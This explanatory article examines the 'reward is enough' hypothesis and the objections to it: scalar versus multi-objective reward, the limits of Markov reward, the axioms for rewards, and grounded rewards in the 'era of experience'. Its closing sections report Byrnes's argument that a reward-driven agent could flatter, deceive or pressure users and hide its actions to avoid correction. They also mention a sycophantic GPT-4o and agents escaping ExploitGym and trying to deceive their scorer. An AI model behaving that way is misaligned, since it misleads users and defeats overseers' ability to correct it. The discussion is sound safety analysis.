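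Silver and colleagues reply that how to build such an agent is the central question of their field, and they leave it open. Still, under their hypothesis, researchers don't need a separate objective for each ability. They also argue that recorded data can't be enough. Recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, would not show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

The most general systems so far learned from human text before they received any reward. The success of chatbots is therefore poor evidence for the conjecture that reward would be enough. It doesn't refute the conjecture either, since that doesn't claim reward is the quickest way to general intelligence.

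In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander proposes a harder test. Designing reinforcement learning agents is itself an intellectual task, so if reward can't teach an agent to do it, reward is not enough for everything people can do. And if people can't design good enough agents, they can't use this route to general AI even if it exists. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Silver, used the experience of many agents in many environments to discover a new rule for updating an agent, which beat human-designed rules on Atari games. This goes only part of the way toward passing Alexander's test, because people still built the system that found the rule, whereas Alexander has in mind an agent that writes the code for another agent.

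### Several aims in one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept much of the argument but object to putting everything into one number. Most decisions outside games involve conflicting aims, such as safety and speed when choosing a taxi's route, and a weighted sum of those aims can rule out reasonable compromises.

| Route | Safety | Speed | Equal weights | Safety 0.3, speed 0.7 | Lower of the two marks |
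|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ring road | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Motorway | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

If safety has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the back streets score 10w and the motorway scores 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, while the ring road always scores 4. No choice of weights makes the ring road best, although many passengers would prefer it.

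The last column shows that the ring road can still score highest on a single number if that number isn't a weighted sum. But the lower mark is known only when the trip is over, so the agent gets no reward until then. Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, such as refusing to give up any safety for speed. When safety and speed can vary continuously, no single number represents that preference exactly, though a very large weight on safety comes close.

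Their more practical argument is that an agent that has learned about safety and speed separately can adapt quickly when its user's priorities change, while an agent that has only received the total reward can't separate their contributions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' driving agents avoided this problem with a single reward because they received its weights as part of their input.

Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single numerical reward is enough for learning, imitation and a basic form of language. They doubt that it would produce subtler uses of language, such as persuading someone while keeping that person's trust. They also think that building a general AI around a single numerical reward would be unwise even if it worked, because the AI would be more likely to behave unsafely.

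### A task that no Markov reward can express

Reward also has a mathematical limit. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and can turn left or right at each. The roads rejoin, so its first turn doesn't affect where it goes next. Its task is to turn in opposite directions at the two junctions. The designer can choose four rewards: a for left and b for right at the first junction, and c for left and d for right at the second.

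| Route | Acceptable | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | Yes | a + d |
| Right, then left | Yes | b + c |
| Left, then left | No | a + c |
| Right, then right | No | b + d |

The two acceptable routes together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable routes therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. Discounting doesn't help, because it only changes the size of c and d.

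Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks in some environments cannot be captured by any *Markov reward*, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. This holds for each of the three ways of specifying a task that they considered: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, and ranking sequences of states and actions.

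"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" presents efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a task or determine that none exists. More importantly for general agents, it proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where an agent will operate before choosing its reward.

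The robot's problem disappears if it remembers its first turn. The state at the second junction then includes that turn, and the designer can reward the robot for going the other way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward is possible. The designer's preferences must satisfy five axioms. Four of them are standard in decision theory:

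- the designer can compare any two outcomes, even if only to be indifferent between them;
- the preferences don't go round in a circle;
- a preference for A over B survives if both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome;
- if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth is new and concerns time. Together the axioms allow the value u of a sequence that begins with step t and continues with h to be written as

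u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. An earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. The robot's task breaks this axiom because the better turn at the second junction is the opposite of the one taken at the first.

If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, a reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The theorem of Abel and colleagues therefore limits rewards that don't depend on the past. It hardly affects a language model whose reward covers a whole conversation.

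The standard axioms can fail too. Bowling and colleagues note that some people think values such as justice and mercy can't be compared. A rule such as "go as fast as possible while keeping expected accidents below a limit" can violate the third and fourth axioms. All five axioms describe a single consistent set of preferences, so they don't help when a chatbot's users disagree.

### Rewards from real consequences

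In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose that a general agent's rewards should be *grounded*, meaning based on what happens after the agent acts. They object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an untried plan, because the expert may not recognise a plan better than any they know. A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example by reporting how a cake tasted rather than judging its recipe.

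The user decides which measurements matter. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that takes in these measurements, along with the user's requests and reactions, and outputs a reward. The agent constantly learns to increase this reward, while the user's occasional feedback changes how the network calculates it.

Suppose a fitness tracker sends a reading every minute and its owner rates the agent's advice once a week. The agent gets 10,080 readings for each rating. If the owner complains of being tired, the network can give more weight to sleep and less to steps, so a little human judgement can change what the agent learns from thousands of readings.

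The agent still couldn't repeat the owner's week to practice on it. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn over months or years and to plan with world models learned from experience. Nobody has yet shown that such long-term learning and planning would provide enough practice to produce the general ability that *Reward is enough* predicts.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, criticised the plan in April 2025. He thinks reinforcement learning could produce very powerful agents, but that the proposed rewards would give them no reason to care about people. A step count goes up even if the tracker is on a dog. A user's approval goes up if the agent helps, but also if it flatters, deceives or pressures the user.

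Silver and Sutton expect users to correct such faults gradually. In their example, an agent is told to make paperclips, and signs of human concern change its reward long before it uses up the Earth's resources. Byrnes replies that a capable agent would foresee that the correction would reduce its reward under its current aims, so it would have a reason to hide what it was doing.

Events since then give each side some support. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of noticing the problem, much as Silver and Sutton would expect, but that model did nothing to prevent its removal. The agents that escaped from ExploitGym in July 2026 looked for ways to deceive their scorer, which is closer to what Byrnes fears. Agents can manipulate real-world measurements as well.

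Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised more than $1 billion in 2026 to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of human data, an approach that relies directly on the third step of *Reward is enough*. Unlike the funding, a broadly capable agent that had never learned from human text would be evidence that this step is sound.

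Sutton's company, Oak Lab, shares its name with OaK, an agent design he presented in 2025. An OaK agent would set itself smaller problems, learn a skill for solving each one, learn what happens when it uses that skill, and use that knowledge to plan. It would learn and plan while in use, with no separate training stage, as the big world hypothesis implies it should. Sutton acknowledges that the design needs networks that keep learning reliably for as long as they run, which researchers do not yet know how to build.
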